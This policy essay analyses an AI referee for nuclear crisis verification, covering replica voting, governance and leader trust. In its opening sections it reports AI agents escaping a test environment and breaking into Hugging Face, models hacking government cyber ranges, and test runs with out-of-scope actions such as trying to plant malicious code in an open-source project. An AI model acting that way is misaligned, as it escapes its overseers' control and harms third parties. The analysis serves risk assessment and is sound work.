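The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One range requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next month,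 the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and had completed a second range that no model had previously solved. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which gives a time of just over five hours, possibly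 for a single run.

The test still favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, no human team was watching for intruders, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

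Zero Energy is more like a government's office network than a referee. A referee would have armed guards, no internet connection and few programs, so an attacker would have fewer openings. But its files and findings would still have to pass through national systems at either end. American nuclear command systems are also moving from analogue to digital equipment, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) says creates new vulnerabilities in cyberspace. The number of possible attackers is likely to grow too, because the National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to reach Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027.

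Defenders can use the same models, and the members should run the best available ones to look for flaws in their own referee before every upgrade. Fixing those flaws quickly is difficult because no member may change the referee alone. The centre advises organisations to repair known flaws within hours, but the commission that was to run the Moscow warning centre had 30 days to reach agreement. One answer is to let any member disconnect a machine immediately, but require every member's approval to repair and reconnect it. The members would then not have to leave a flawed machine connected while they negotiate, although one of them could abuse the rule to shut the referee down.

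An attack doesn't have to come from a government. In July, OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) concludes from the breach that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that several independent barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions they have no authority to use, though it says the breach doesn't show that a language model could get into nuclear command systems. Agents like these could disable a referee during a confrontation, and A and B might then have to decide what to do before anyone knew that neither was responsible.

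In 122 test runs, the AI Security Institute found 19 AI actions outside the permitted scope, including an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). A referee would probably depend on open-source software too, so its members should keep their own inspected copy and never update it automatically from the internet.

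### Five replicas and a vote

Suppose the referee runs as five copies, called replicas, each at a different site. Every government sends its encrypted file to all five, and the replicas compare hashes of the files so that no government can send one flight plan to some replicas and a different plan to the rest. Each replica then works out its own answer and signs it. The terminal in each capital counts the answers and accepts one that at least three replicas share. No central machine should do the counting, because an attacker who took it over could ignore the replicas.

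A corrupted replica could also send "match" to A and "no match" to B. Three sound replicas would normally outvote it, but in a close case they might split two to one, and two corrupted replicas could then give each government a different majority. The terminals should therefore exchange the signed votes they receive, since two contradictory votes signed by the same replica would expose it.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one replica, and success at one site makes success at the others no more likely. These numbers are illustrative. The chance of controlling at least three of the five is:

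10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The three terms are the chances that an attacker controls exactly three, four and five replicas. Voting reduces the risk of a false finding from 10% to about 0.9%.

If all five replicas share the same flaw, however, an attacker who can exploit it at one site can exploit it everywhere, and the risk returns to 10%. Even a 2% chance that an attacker finds such a flaw would raise the total risk to about 2.8%, assuming the separate 10% risks remain. Adding two more replicas would reduce that only to 2.3%. The members would therefore do better to vary the chips, operating systems and guards than to keep adding identical copies. Different chips sometimes produce different text because of rounding, but the terminals only have to compare short answers such as "match". None of these measures protects against a convincing forged file, which could mislead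 every replica.

Integrity (nobody has altered the answer) also trades off against availability (an answer arrives at all). The next table keeps the 10% chance of takeover and separately assumes that each replica is working and connected 90% of the time.

| Votes required | Replicas an attacker needs to fake a finding | Replicas an attacker needs to block one | Chance of a false finding | Chance that enough replicas answer |
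|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica, no vote | 1 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 99% |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 92% |
| All five | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring all five replicas to agree makes a false finding very unlikely, but the system would answer only 59% of the time. One captured replica could also block every finding. If three are enough, the system would answer 99% of the time. The better choice depends on how long the leaders can wait. For a question about a launch, the members might accept three matching votes as soon as they arrive. For a question about an intrusion or a suspicious exercise, they could wait a day for the other two votes and have engineers find out why any replica disagreed.

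The calculation assumes that break-ins and failures are independent, but a state that guards two sites can tamper with both or unplug both. Under the four-vote rule, that state could block any finding. No member should control enough sites to do this by itself.

Replicas also make secrets harder to protect. Each one decrypts the full files, so an attacker needs to get into only one. If each machine independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least one of five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The members could send the most sensitive files to fewer sites, but this would weaken the vote because fewer replicas could take part. For simple comparisons, such as whether two launch points match, they could use multi-party computation so that no single machine holds both states' data.

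### CATALINK

CATALINK, a proposed hotline for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, is the closest worked-out design for technology that rivals would both have to trust. It comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and grew out of a 2019 Stanford workshop. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), from the same institute, describes three parts. The Puck is a simple device on which a leader writes and receives text messages. The Broker chooses a route for each message. If other networks fail, the Broker can use the ROCCS, a permanently active mesh network that passes messages along many paths and on several radio frequencies.

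The designers rely on simplicity. They want users to know what every line of code does and how all the pieces of hardware interact, and they plan to prove mathematically that the system does what it should. The prototype code is public. In *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*, Minnich (2020) argued for extending this openness to the hardware, down to the silicon.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, each government would build its own devices from the shared design, using parts from suppliers it trusts, so no state would have to accept another's equipment. Officials would exchange encryption keys in person, and specialists from around the world would try to break into the system before anyone used it. CATALINK would stay separate from every country's NC3 and supplement existing hotlines. States would not each build their own ROCCS, because a global network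 needs shared ownership and agreed maintenance.

CATALINK is still a proposal. Switzerland and Germany have promised political and financial support through 2027. The institute held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 but is looking for state supporters. Nobody has tested whether the United States, Russia and China would all trust an open design.

A referee could borrow much of the CATALINK approach. If each host state built its replica from a public design with its own parts, a fault hidden by one supplier would not reach all five replicas. A flaw in the design itself would reach them all, which is why the outside break-in tests matter. But a referee has to interpret what it receives, whereas a hotline only has to deliver a message unchanged. Engineers cannot explain a model's billions of weights the way they can explain every line of a short program. The approach therefore suits the parts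 around the model, such as the terminals, the vote counting and the program that matches launches to notices.

CATALINK would also be useful as the referee's backup. Its Puck is meant to deliver texts "in minutes", which is fast enough for negotiation but could use up much of the ten minutes or less that a president might have.

### When the referee goes silent

Members need to agree in peacetime not to treat the referee's silence as evidence of an attack. Otherwise a broken cable could set off the kind of alert the system is meant to prevent. The European Leadership Network warns that AI and cyber operations make it harder to tell apart a malfunction, manipulated information and a deliberate attack, any of which could silence the referee.

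The rule is harder to justify than it looks. Suppose A's leaders put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10, as in the earlier crisis example, and the referee stops answering. If B would silence it in half of all attacks, and it otherwise fails only 1% of the time, silence is 50 times more likely during an attack. The odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. But if hackers, overloaded links and technical faults would silence it 20% of the time even without an attack, silence is only 2.5 times more likely during one, and the probability is 20%. Making the referee more reliable therefore makes its failure more alarming.

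A treaty can't change what the referee's silence implies, but each member could promise not to launch weapons or raise its alert level because of silence alone. B might exploit that promise by disabling the referee just before an attack, but A would still have its own satellites and radars and could respond fully to what they detected. The promise is safe only for a state that has kept those sensors and the staff to run them, since a government that let its radars decay because it had a referee would have good reason to panic when the referee failed.

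Members should treat an outage differently from a refusal. If every replica is working but B has not sent its file, the terminals should report "no finding, file missing", and A may reasonably ask B why. "Cannot tell" means instead that the referee examined the evidence and found it insufficient. B could try to disguise a refusal as an outage, so the replicas should regularly test their connection to each capital and log the results.

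The fallback procedure has to be short enough for a tired duty officer to follow. One illustrative version is:

1. The replicas send a signed "working" message every few seconds. If too few arrive, each terminal shows "referee unavailable" and marks its last finding as out of date.
2. The duty officers call each other on an existing hotline and read an agreed text stating when they lost contact and whether they changed anything on their side.
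3. Each state goes back to its own warning procedures, exactly as if the referee did not exist.
4. If the officers cannot settle what happened, leaders or senior commanders speak directly, with a third state ready to relay messages if the line fails.
5. Engineers from all the members preserve the logs and check the fingerprints before they restart anything.

Partial failures are harder to handle. Suppose a finding reaches state A, but A does not know whether state B has received it. B can send a receipt, but then B does not know whether the receipt arrived, and if A acknowledges the receipt, A has the same doubt about the acknowledgment. No number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain, so the rule has to work without certainty. A should use the finding, share it with B over the hotline, and not treat B's lack of a reply as rejection.

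Communication between human commanders needs protection too. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that AI-generated audio and video could disrupt communication in a crisis, so a familiar voice on the telephone is no longer enough to identify a rival commander. Officers could confirm each other's identity with codes they had exchanged in person. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that American officials announced plans for a US–China incident line on AI risk in September 2026. Such a line might also carry reports of a referee's failure.

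The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly and including cyber disruption in crisis communication procedures. The states supervising a referee could go further by switching it off without warning several times a year, on quiet days, and timing how long their officers take to reach each other. These drills would help officers get used to the referee going silent and show whether any command post had started to depend on it without telling its own government.

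## Who would own and supervise the referee

Whoever orders those drills would need the power to switch the referee off for an hour, and could probably use it to shut the referee down permanently. The plan for the Moscow warning centre gave such powers to a Joint Commission, whose members had to agree on every decision. A referee's supervising body would have more to decide, including whether to retrain the model, replace it or ask it new questions.

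### Six decisions

The body would have to decide who may join, which principles the model follows, when to update it, who may ask it questions, who sees the answers and who can switch it off. Choosing a voting rule for these decisions would be hard, because a rule that prevents one kind of abuse usually permits another.

| Decision | Risk if every member must agree | Risk if a majority can decide |
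|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member | Two rivals keep out a third nuclear state | One side brings in its allies and their votes |
| Changing the principles | Outdated principles stay in force | The losing side faces a judge it never approved |
| Updating the model | A known flaw stays in place | A bloc installs a model that favours it |
| Accepting a question | The accused refuses every awkward question | A bloc fishes for one state's secrets |
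| Releasing a finding | The accused suppresses it | A bloc releases only the findings it likes |
| Switching the system off | A faulty system keeps running | A bloc silences the referee before an attack |

The members would need to be especially careful with updates, because a more capable system could be harder to hold to the principles they had negotiated. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current AI systems follow a set of agreed principles after a few years of research, but that this may be extremely difficult with future systems.

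The referee's job could also grow without anyone deciding that it should. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends "firebreaks" in national systems, so that a support tool cannot gradually take on riskier decisions without new tests and fresh authorisation. If a referee matched launches to notices reliably for five years, its members would be tempted to ask it what a rival intends. The treaty should require them to vote before they expand its job in this way.

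### Two rivals, many members or a neutral host

A bilateral body would be the simplest option. The two governments would have equal rights, nobody could outvote either of them, and few officials would handle the secrets. But each government could veto any decision, and no third party could break a deadlock. The body might also stop working whenever the two governments stopped talking, as they did over Yugoslavia in 1999.

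A multilateral agency could survive a quarrel between two of its members. The other members could supply money, staff and independent sensors, and could press a rival that was blocking a reasonable repair. But the rivals would care a lot about who those members were, because each would see the other's allies as extra votes for the other side. Including more governments would also mean more officials who might leak information.

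A neutral state or organisation could instead own the machines and employ the staff, with the rivals as its clients. It could keep the referee running even when the rivals were not speaking to each other. But it would have to resist pressure from much stronger states, and it might have few engineers able to check an advanced model. It would also probably have to buy the chips, and perhaps the model, from companies in the rival states.

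The most workable arrangement may be for the rivals to jointly control the principles and the updates, where each will insist on a veto, while a neutral operator runs the machines under rules it cannot change. Nobody has tried this with an AI system. The closest precedents are the IAEA, which has had to judge its own members, and Intelsat, which let a company from its strongest member run its satellite system.

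### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA's statute puts a Board of Governors in charge, made up of 35 states with one vote each. The outgoing Board picks the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state in any region those ten leave out. The General Conference of all members elects another 22. Most Board decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but the budget needs two-thirds. Members share the regular costs on a scale that follows the UN's principles for assessing its own members' dues, and the Board may accept voluntary contributions.

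The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the conference's approval. Under the statute, neither the Director General nor the staff, including guards, may take instructions from any government. An amendment binds every member once the conference has approved it by a two-thirds vote and two-thirds of the members have ratified it. A member that won't accept an amendment may leave.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites despite years of investigation by the agency, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.

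Twenty-three states voted for that resolution, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran's ambassador called it a "political tool" and said Iran would cooperate only as far as circumstances and safety allowed. LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says China, Russia and Iran had already argued that the agency had no legal basis for the referral.

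Iran has stayed in the agency, but inspectors have had no access to its key nuclear sites since the June 2025 war, and the fate of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is uncertain. The bombing makes it hard to tell how much of this resulted from the Board's finding. Still, a state that dislikes a finding can stop supplying information without leaving the agency. Friendly states may also protect it elsewhere, as Russia and China can by vetoing sanctions in the Security Council.

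Even a two-thirds threshold would not have prevented Iran's referral, because 23 of the 34 states that took part, counting abstentions, voted for it. The deeper problem for a referee is that inspectors gathered the evidence but governments voted on what it meant, so Iran could attack the finding by pointing to the governments that voted. A referee's members would do better to give governments no part in the finding.

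### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications network. It shows how a dominant state can share some control, though it never had to judge its members. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States therefore started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

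Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the Europeans held out for 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, dropped to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return. An American company, Comsat, managed the system, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Members that disliked American control could wait for the renegotiation that the first agreement had promised. The new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, gradually moved management from Comsat to Intelsat, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems, which later competed with Intelsat.

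Rival nuclear states could not copy the voting shares, since neither would join as the junior partner. The 60-day deadline is more useful. A referee's treaty could let an urgent repair take effect after 72 hours unless a member objects in writing with reasons, so that no member could block the repair by failing to reply. The promise to renegotiate would also help, because governments can accept an imperfect arrangement more easily for five years than permanently.

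But Intelsat's founders were allies. The United States kept the negotiations out of the UN partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. In 1971 the Soviets set up a small rival network, Intersputnik.

### What recent proposals say about adversaries

Recent proposals for building advanced AI internationally also leave out the main adversary, at least at first. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a project led by the United States with its allies. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. He still wants agreements with adversaries. The allied project could share censored versions of its risk assessments with them, and might even admit their inspectors, to show that it was not hiding a dangerous system.

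Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, proposes a project in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Changing the model's basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. China could join later but would not be a founder, on the presumption that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists doubted that an IAEA-style body would suit AI, because private companies lead its development. They thought small agreements and regular expert talks were more plausible places to start.

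Theft is less of a worry with a referee. Both rivals would have to inspect its weights anyway, and it would not need the most powerful model in the world, so neither would gain much by stealing the weights. The secret files would still be worth stealing, though. Belfield and Forethought are designing institutions that would help decide who leads in AI, which a referee would not do. Their reluctance to include China is therefore weak evidence against a joint referee, although neither has worked out how rivals with equal votes would run an institution together.

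### A vote on one finding

Suppose seven states supervise the referee: A and three allies, B and one ally, and a neutral state. One of A's warning satellites stops transmitting. A asks whether somebody jammed it, and the referee finds an 85% probability that one of B's ships did.

If every member must approve the release of a finding, B will block any that blames it, but this may not protect B for long. Suppose that 20 out of 100 findings would blame B and 80 would clear it. If B blocks only the 20, the other members will learn that a blocked finding is one that blames B. B could disguise this by also blocking 40 of the findings that clear it, so that only a third of the blocked findings (20 of 60) blamed it. But B would then lose half the findings that could have reassured A, and A would get no answer 60% of the time.

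Under majority rule, A's bloc has the four votes it needs to release the finding against B, and it can withhold the next one, which blames A. Suppose the model is even-handed and, over several years, produces five findings against each side. The released record would show five against B and none against A. B could fairly call the institution biased, even though the model was not, and might then leave and withdraw its data.

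Changing the voting threshold only changes who can suppress a finding. A two-thirds rule would require five votes. To release a finding against B, A's bloc would need the neutral state's vote, so both sides would court and threaten that state. A finding against A would need at least two votes from A's own bloc, because B, its ally and the neutral state have only three. Requiring both A and B to approve would restore the veto.

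### Release without a vote

The members could instead agree in peacetime that the referee sends every finding to all the parties immediately. Each capital's terminal would receive the signed answers directly, so no official could hold them back. B could still try to block the question, so the treaty would have to let any state directly affected by an event ask a question from the agreed list without permission. If B then refused to supply its file, the terminals would report that too.

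The drawback is that nobody could stop a mistaken finding from going out. If the referee issued 200 findings a year and 1% were wrong, the rival governments would receive two false findings a year, issued with their joint authority. A panel of experts might catch one of them, but an hour's review would make a finding about a launch useless, and the panel's members would regain the power to delay findings.

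A correction might also come too late. Israel began its strikes on Iran one day after the IAEA Board's finding against the country. Israel may well have planned the strikes whatever the Board decided, but governments can act before an appeal is finished.

Setting different deadlines for different kinds of findings would reduce the harm. A finding about a launch would go out at once. A finding about who jammed a satellite could wait 24 hours while A and B checked it and wrote down any objections. It would then go out automatically with the objections attached. If engineers later found an error, the correction would go to the same people by the same route.

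The referee should also send its findings to governments rather than the public, because public accusations make it harder for a leader to back down. Any member could still leak the findings that suited it. The treaty could discourage leaks by allowing other members to publish related findings in reply, and the signatures would expose forgeries.

### How one state could capture the institution

A state could gain hidden or lasting influence over the referee through its buildings, funding, staff or suppliers, even without planting a hidden allegiance in the model.

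The government that hosts a site controls its electricity, its road access and its staff's visas. It could hold up B's engineer at the border when the site needed him. IAEA members grant their agency legal immunities, and a referee's members could do the same, but a host that wanted to interfere might ignore those immunities.

A member that pays 40% of the costs can threaten to stop paying. If the body kept a year's costs in reserve, it could cover the shortfall for two and a half years while it looked for other money. Gifts are harder to guard against. If A paid for better analysis of naval data, the referee might become much better at judging B's submarines than A's bombers, even if nobody lied. Members should pay voluntary contributions into a common fund that no donor can direct.

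Seconded staff stay on their own government's payroll and return to it for their next promotion, so a rule like the IAEA's ban on outside instructions would be difficult to enforce on a colonel with a two-year posting. Ordinary vetting would not help much either. Belfield notes that many secure government sites require citizenship and exclude people with close family in hostile states. Under such rules, the staff from each rival state would fail the other's security checks.

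Dependence on suppliers may be the hardest problem. Belfield reports that each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Two of the most important companies, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, are in places with close ties to Washington. The most capable models come from a few American and Chinese companies. One of these might stop supporting the referee's model, or its government might order it to.

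A company and its government may also have a dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over its AI safeguards, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a lesson for everybody working on AI and nuclear weapons. If the referee rented its model over a network, it could lose access in a day. The members should own complete copies of the weights and software, with the right to modify them, and keep several years' supply of spare chips, though they would still depend on outside companies for the next model.

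### Testing the remedies

Under a two-key rule, nobody could change the model, the principles or the list of questions without signatures from both A and B. This would prevent an open takeover, but it would also let each side veto repairs. For example, if engineers discovered that the model too readily treats A's launch notices as true, A could refuse to sign the repair because it benefits from the flaw. To discourage this, the treaty could require that once either side demonstrates a flaw on agreed test cases, the referee stops answering that type of question until both sign a repair. A would then lose those answers too if it blocked the repair.

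Belfield describes chips that would start a job only after every party had approved it cryptographically, and compares this to giving each party a veto. Such chips would work well for approving updates to the referee. They would be dangerous in daily operation, because one member could keep the referee from running in a crisis by withholding its approval, so the members would have to approve long periods of operation in advance.

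Switching the system off needs a different rule. Forethought's 2026 note suggests nine founding members and would give the leaders of each one a kill switch, to stop the United States from seizing the project. If each founder had a 2% chance of using the switch during a crisis, independently of the others, the chance of a shutdown would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If a shutdown required at least two founders, the chance would fall to about 1.3%.

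A project that builds powerful AI can tolerate an unnecessary shutdown, but an attacker may want the referee to shut down. A worried government could instead disconnect its own terminal, tell the other governments, and leave the system running. Shutting down the whole referee could require the agreement of both rivals, or of one rival and the neutral operator. Any member could still disconnect a single suspect machine.

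Rotating the staff every two years would make it harder for one government to build a network at a site, but more people would know the system. Over ten years, 200 people would fill forty posts, and each of them could go home and advise on how to mislead the referee. The members could rotate guards and operators among the sites but keep a few engineers for longer, who would always work in pairs from rival states.

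The IAEA's statute requires the agency to spread out any nuclear material it stores, so that no country or region holds a large amount. Spreading out the referee's replicas in the same way would limit what any one host could do. But it would not help if every replica ran a model with the same planted preference, or if one member could bankrupt them all.

Exit rules have to allow for a state that leaves in anger. A year's notice period cannot force a government to keep sending data. The treaty could require the departing state to pay what it owes, inspectors to erase the replica on its territory, and the other members to cancel its keys. The departing state would still keep what it had learned about the model's weaknesses, so the remaining members would have to retrain or replace the model before relying on it again.

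### States outside the main rivalry

A referee for the United States and Russia, or for the United States and China, would leave out seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Its sensors would still detect their missile tests, and a member might ask the referee about them. India could become the subject of a finding without a vote or a copy of it. At a minimum, the treaty should require the referee to send every finding to the state it concerns. India and Pakistan could also run a separate referee based on the same public design, with their own rules and principles. That would be simpler than joining a body that other rivals had built for themselves.

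Britain and France have their own nuclear submarines, so a full picture of the seas would need their data. But Moscow and Beijing would probably count British and French votes as extra American ones, especially since London and Paris sponsored the resolution against Iran with Washington. Britain and France might instead contribute data and receive findings without voting on updates.

Giving a state a seat could also imply acceptance of its nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. Other parties to the treaty gave up such weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Reserving seats for every nuclear-armed state would reward North Korea for building a bomb, and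 states that had kept their promise not to build one would have reason to object. Membership could instead depend on other criteria, such as testing long-range missiles or contributing sensors.

States without nuclear weapons could offer independent sensors, neutral sites and staff who work for neither rival. They also have a stake in the findings, since fallout or a stray missile could reach them. In return for their data, they could receive any finding about an event on or above their territory. Giving them every finding would be riskier, because even a short answer reveals a little about the secrets behind it. A and B would probably allow fewer questions in response. A state that hosted a replica would have a stronger claim to a seat on the supervising body, because anyone who wanted to disable the referee would have a reason to attack that state's territory.

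## Whether governments would join and leaders would listen

A state might stay out even if it were offered a seat, a veto and a replica on its own soil. Its choice would depend on what it expected the referee to change in a crisis, so it helps to understand first why disputes between governments turn into wars.

### Why governments miss deals that would suit both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why governments fight. Every side in a war loses lives and resources. If two governments knew how a war would end, they could agree on a similar outcome in advance and avoid those losses.

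Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins it with probability p, and whoever wins, A loses an amount a from the war and B loses b. Fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both than war. If p is 0.6 and the losses are 0.10 and 0.15, that means any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75.

Fearon argued that governments miss such deals for two main reasons. They have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and they have reason to lie about it because seeming stronger gets them better terms. They also cannot always make promises that the other side will trust, because no higher authority enforces those promises. He gave less weight to disputes over things that nobody can divide, since governments can usually trade something else.

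An advantage in striking first makes promises especially hard to trust. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first, but only 0.4 if B attacks first. A deal is safe only if the difference between those probabilities, 0.4, is no larger than the combined damage from war to both sides, here 0.25. Whatever the deal, at least one side would therefore do better by attacking, even if both had the same information.

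Nuclear war would be far worse for two states than losing almost any dispute between them, so nearly any deal is better than war. The danger is that a leader comes to believe the other side has already launched or is about to.

### What a referee could change

In a simple invented case, A's leader hears that missiles are on their way. Waiting leads to 100 units of harm if the attack is real and none if the warning is false. Launching at once leads to 80 units either way, because it saves some of A's forces but makes war certain. Launching looks better only if the leader thinks the probability of an attack is above 80%.

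In the earlier crisis example, A's alarm put that probability at 91%, which is over the line. A report of no launch from an independent source lowered it to 17%, so the leader would wait. The same report from B's sensors lowered it only to 84%, so the leader would still launch. A referee with independent evidence could therefore change the decision, while one that relied on the suspected attacker's data might not. The line also depends on A's forces. If A's submarines could retaliate whatever happened, launching at once would save very little, and the line might be at 98%.

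The referee could establish less about a government's willingness to fight. B's flight plan shows where a missile was going, but not how much B's leader would risk for an island, and the leader may not know either. Governments try to show resolve through steps that are expensive or dangerous, such as dispersing bombers. A referee could confirm to A that the bombers had moved, but not whether B was bluffing.

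Promises fall somewhere in between. Suppose B has agreed to keep its submarines in port for a week. B would gain 10 by breaking the promise if nobody noticed in time, and lose 20 if somebody did. B does better by cheating when the chance of detection is below one in three. A referee that raised that chance from 20% to 50% would make the promise believable without enforcing anything. This works for a submarine that takes days to reach its station, but not for a surprise attack, which the referee would detect only when the missiles were in the air.

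A referee could not bind a government's successors either. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the economist Guo Shan said President Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised Beijing, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A Chinese official deciding whether to hand over launch data would have to consider the next president as well as the current one.

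### Reasons to stay out

States that gain from their rivals' uncertainty are the most likely to refuse to join. A government with a small arsenal may want its rival to be unsure how many missiles would survive a first strike, and one that practises nuclear brinkmanship may want its exercises to look like the start of an attack. An AI system that quickly identified a harmless exercise would deprive either government of a source of pressure on its rival.

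By one argument, such states would join anyway. If proving innocence were easy, every innocent government would do it, and silence would look like guilt. The governments with the least to hide would join first, those with slightly more to hide would follow to avoid suspicion, and so on. But this holds only if guilt is the only reason for silence. A government may also keep quiet to protect a satellite or an intelligence source, and as long as everyone knows this, its refusal reveals little.

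A government could also join in peacetime, enjoy the reputation of a responsible power, and then withhold its files in a nuclear crisis. Its signature would therefore be little evidence of how it would act in one, and a record of sending files during smaller confrontations would be a better guide.

As the leading AI power, the United States has a further reason to hold back. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters after Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This objection is weakened by the fact that a referee would not need America's best model. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also reports his opposition to what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. That objection is harder to overcome, because a referee's members would have to accept rules that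 none of them could change alone.

A referee could even encourage risk-taking. If B expects the referee to clear up any misunderstanding, it may feel freer to test missiles during a confrontation. The members could reduce this risk by keeping the existing duty to give notice of launches and by treating late notice as a breach even when the referee finds that the launch was harmless.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

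Some governments may want automation for the opposite purpose, to make a nuclear threat more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, start from the difficulty of coercing others with nuclear threats. A target that can retaliate may not believe the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal, and the strong norm against nuclear use adds to the doubt. A machine that would fire automatically could make the threat more believable by taking the choice away from a leader who might lose his nerve.

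They tested this in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the British public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with a nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when automation was behind it.

The experiment tested automated threats, so it provides no direct evidence about whether leaders would believe a referee. Its respondents also faced an imaginary crisis with no deadline and no advisers. The experiment is still relevant to which governments would join, because it suggests that a state intent on coercing others could gain from automation that a pledge of human control would forbid.

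The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, though for defence. Its Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, would watch for a nuclear attack and, if it lost contact with the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level official. Schwartz and Horowitz note that two American writers have called for an American equivalent. The most a referee could do is help officers avoid a false alarm that might set off such a system.

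### Too much trust and too little

Officers and leaders could misuse a referee's advice by accepting it without checking. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. A nuclear alert would put officers and leaders under the same pressure to react quickly and trust the referee.

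People also abandon machines too readily. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who saw a forecasting program make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster, even when the program had done better. Leaders might therefore ignore a correct finding from an AI referee because it had made one earlier mistake, even after five years of good findings.

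Whether leaders would trust the referee too much or too little seems to depend on their experience with AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This overtrust was weaker among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary citizens doing a simple task, so the result may not apply to presidents. If it does, a short briefing on the referee could be worse than none, and leaders would need repeated practice with findings that were sometimes wrong.

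A duty officer may use the referee every week, while a president might first use it with eight minutes left to decide. The officer's experience helps only if the president asks for it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, quoted by VOA, warned that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions stay with people.

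### When the referee contradicts national intelligence

Leaders have rejected a neutral finding before. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Most American intelligence agencies had mistakenly judged that it had. Vice President Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within days.

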